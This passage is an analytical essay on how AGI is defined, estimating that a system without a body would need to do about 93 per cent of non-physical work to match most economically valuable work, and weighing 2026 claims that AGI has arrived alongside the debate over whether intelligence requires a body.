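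A common alternative sets the standard at remote work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of artificial general intelligence dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term shifted first to thinking tasks and later to whatever a person could do "sitting at a computer". That history is a reason for some suspicion, since people narrowed the definition to fit what machines could do. But the standard is practical to test. Employers already hire people they never meet, so anyone can give a system the same account, files and colleagues as a remote employee. The standard may also cover some physical work, if a system that could do every remote job could also operate remote-controlled machines.

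Sexton (2025) reports in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that some researchers consider embodied AI, which learns by acting on its surroundings through a robot or a vehicle, a prerequisite for AGI. One reason is that many people want a general-purpose robot from AGI, and a system that could never act in the world would be much less useful. The more ambitious reason is that general ability may develop only in a system that acts and has to deal with the results. People who argue this concede that AI has reached human level at many separate abilities without a body. GPT-6 Astra outranked the trained policies on a public robot ranking, which is some evidence against this argument, though the model failed more than three quarters of its attempts.

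| Definition | Evidence that would satisfy it | Could a system without a body qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Better results than people get, without supervision, on work that makes up more than half of the economy | Barely, if "most" means hours |
| Cognitive abilities | The scores of a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Yes |
| Remote work | Employers can fill almost any remote job with the system for months, with nobody repairing its output | Yes |
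| Body required | A robot does unfamiliar practical jobs in unfamiliar places about as well as a person | No |

### The 93 per cent

Physical tasks take up about 46 per cent of US working time, so a system that can't move anything can do at most 54 per cent. If $p$ is the physical share, the share of all other work that the system must do to reach half of the total is

$$r = \frac{0.5}{1-p} = \frac{0.5}{0.54} \approx 0.93$$

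To have general economic capability, a language model that did no physical work would have to do about 93 per cent of non-physical work. To satisfy OpenAI's charter, it would also have to do that work better than people and largely unsupervised. Non-physical work includes filling in spreadsheets, teaching a class, calming an angry customer and interviewing a witness.

A system without a body could leave out only 4 of the 54 percentage points. Anthropic's estimates imply that at least 8 of those 54 points are work that today's language models can't speed up much, most of it highly interpersonal. The system would therefore have to do at least half of that work, as well as every desk task that language models can now help with.

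The result depends heavily on the 46 per cent figure, which comes from Claude's ratings of tasks. If the true share were 40 per cent, the system would need to do 83 per cent of the rest. If it were 50 per cent or higher, no system without a body could do more than half of all work. The share is probably that high for the world as a whole, because a larger proportion of people in poorer countries farm, build and carry things for a living. Counting unpaid work also lowers the limit. If cooking, cleaning and other housework add 30 hours to every 100 paid hours, and all of it is physical, a system without a body could do at most 54 hours in 130, or about 42 per cent.

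OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether to count hours at all. The table shows how the requirement changes with other ways of counting.

| What counts | Most the system could do (% of all work) | Share of that it must do to reach half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, with no body | 54 | 93 |
| Pay, with no body, if physical work pays about a third less per hour | 63 | 79 |
| Hours, with robots wherever they are cheaper than people | 54.3 | 92 |
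| Hours, with robots in any setting where they can do the work | 88 | 57 |
| Hours, with no robots, if the system's instructions halve the time people need for physical tasks | 77 | 65 |

### Counting pay instead of hours

"Economically valuable" suggests that an hour of a lawyer's time should count for more than an hour of a packer's. Anthropic found that people in the jobs where Claude does most earn 47 per cent more than people in jobs where it does almost none, so pay in the second group is about 68 per cent of pay in the first. Applying that ratio to every physical hour gives the second row of the table:

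$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.68} \approx 0.63$$

The system would then need to do 79 per cent of non-physical work. This figure is probably too low, because it comes from comparing jobs at opposite ends of the range, whereas a machinist earns the same for an hour of programming as for an hour of clamping. Measured by pay, the requirement is likely to be between 79 and 93 per cent.

Pay also changes when machines take over the work, because spending shifts towards bottleneck tasks. In the worked example of growth, with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in computer-based work cuts its share of the value of output from 54 per cent to about a tenth. A system could therefore do most economically valuable work when measured at the prices before it arrived, but only a small part at the prices that result from its use. A claim based on pay is therefore incomplete without the date of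 the prices it uses.

### Counting robots as the system's tools

A carpenter who uses a saw still cuts the wood, and an AI system that can operate robots should likewise get credit for what the robots do. Anthropic estimates that robots can do tasks making up 34 per cent of working hours, which would raise the share within the system's reach to 88 per cent. The system would then need to do 57 per cent of that work, a far easier target than the 93 per cent it would need without robots.

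But most of the 34 per cent is work that robots do only in limited settings, with software made for one kind of job. Being able to order a driverless taxi does not make the taxi a language model's tool. A fair count would include only robots that the system can run, at a cost somebody would pay. If it includes robots only where they are already cheaper than people, the requirement hardly changes.

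The number of robots that language models can run is growing quickly. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, puts language models first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Across the five sets of robot tasks that Playground follows, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress during that year, also improved sharply. If this pace holds, Playground expects that within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, in minutes and for about 12 dollars each.

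Three months is a short period from which to project a year, and Playground itself reports that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. If a task takes five minutes, a price of 12 dollars also comes to 144 dollars an hour, which few employers would pay for packing or cleaning. A system could therefore be capable of a large share of physical work long before employers used it for much of that work.

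### Counting people who follow its instructions

A system could also get physical work done by telling people what to do. Giving it full credit for the result would be a mistake, because a satellite navigation system would then be doing the work of every taxi driver who follows it. Giving it no credit seems wrong as well, since planning and supervising are jobs that employers pay for. (They already fall within the non-physical 54 per cent.)

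A better measure is how much human labour the instructions save. If they halved the time that people need for physical tasks, the system would in effect take over 23 of the 46 points, and would need to do 65 per cent of the work it could reach. Instructions might instead save skill. If they let a novice on 20 dollars an hour do the work of a machinist on 35, they would cut the pay for that work by 43 per cent without saving any hours. There is no good evidence yet for savings on this scale. In the laboratory trial with 2025 models, novices with a model's help were no more likely than those without it to finish the main series of tasks.

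Having people to do the physical work doesn't guarantee good management either. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed on its own, with staff to do the manual tasks. The failures Huxiu lists were of judgement. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought, and lost 62,000 dollars in its first four months.

### Who has claimed that AGI is here

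In May 2025 Sexton reported a "near-consensus" among experts that a system qualifying as AGI would appear before 2030. Sexton described AGI as an AI that exceeds the intellect of every human, which leaves out manual work unless one also thinks AGI needs a body. That October, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent for progress towards a standard that was also purely cognitive.

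Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February comment in *Nature*, that AGI had already arrived. They took AGI to mean a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they look for evidence at three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where another group at the university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it. They concluded that the best language models met the first two levels. They deliberately left out physical work. They also rejected economic tests because they saw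 speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not part of it.

The claims from industry came in September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and welcomed people to "the AGI era". Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level idea. The agreement had once attached consequences to reaching AGI, but a fixed term has replaced them. Shortly before the launch, Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term.

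Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, went further and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA processors. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. We therefore cannot tell whether they were counting physical work.

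The most striking evidence in their favour was Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model explores unfamiliar computer environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. Astra achieved this with an adapter that keeps OpenAI's reasoning from one request to the next. With the test's standard software it scored 62.7 per cent. Wu argues that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone, and that the higher one measures a whole system tuned for the purpose. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, said it did not claim that Astra was AGI. Anyone who counts the adapter as part of the system has little reason to exclude a robot arm on principle.

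All of these scores come from work on a computer, and they fall as the tasks come to resemble a job. Wu lists 97.6 per cent on very hard mathematics, 59.3 per cent on complex professional tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test modelled on office procedures. Huxiu adds that the length of task Astra can handle alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required reliability rises from 50 to 80 per cent. On the Remote Labor Index, even the best model failed most projects in November. None of these percentages is a share of working hours, but a system that could do 93 per cent of the country's non-physical work should do much better on all of them. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) settled on "proto-AGI", partly because there was no proof that Astra was superior at most economically valuable work. That label seems right by the charter's standard.

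Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it has not, since nobody would dispute the status of a system that clearly qualified. That doesn't follow, because people who use four different definitions would still disagree about a system that met only two of them, however capable it was.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that a language model can't be generally intelligent without a body. The passage appears in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought less of his intelligence for that. Chen and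 colleagues regard the demand for a body as a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI.

Several readers of Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. Human minds also control movement, so the alien on the radio might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in their sense. Will Conner replied that the serious version of the objection is about whether a system gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it, as Hawking did throughout his life, not whether it has a human body. Conner's point is somewhat weaker since February, because language models that run a robot or explore an unfamiliar computer environment do get such feedback. Story's objection is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues would have to say which human abilities count as cognitive and why hand control isn't one of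 them.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right about intelligence, their argument doesn't apply to the economy. Hawking was one of the most able physicists of his time, but no builder could have employed him to lay a roof. A million systems as clever as Hawking, with no way of moving a tile, could do none of the physical work that makes up 46 per cent of working hours, though their advice or inventions might help other people do it. Chen and colleagues don't dispute this, since they reject economic standards altogether. The arrival of general intelligence in their sense would not mean that machines can now do most jobs.

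Economic capability may not require general intelligence either. OpenAI's definition refers to "systems", in the plural. A country could hand most of its work to driverless lorries, warehouse arms, milking machines and office software, none of which could do any of the others' jobs. If each outperformed people at its own work without supervision, together they would arguably meet the charter's wording, even though none of them had general intelligence. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that economic definitions of this kind changed the subject from what a mind can do to how much useful work gets done. For a forecast of jobs or growth, however, the amount of work done is the relevant quantity, and it includes physical work such as roofing.
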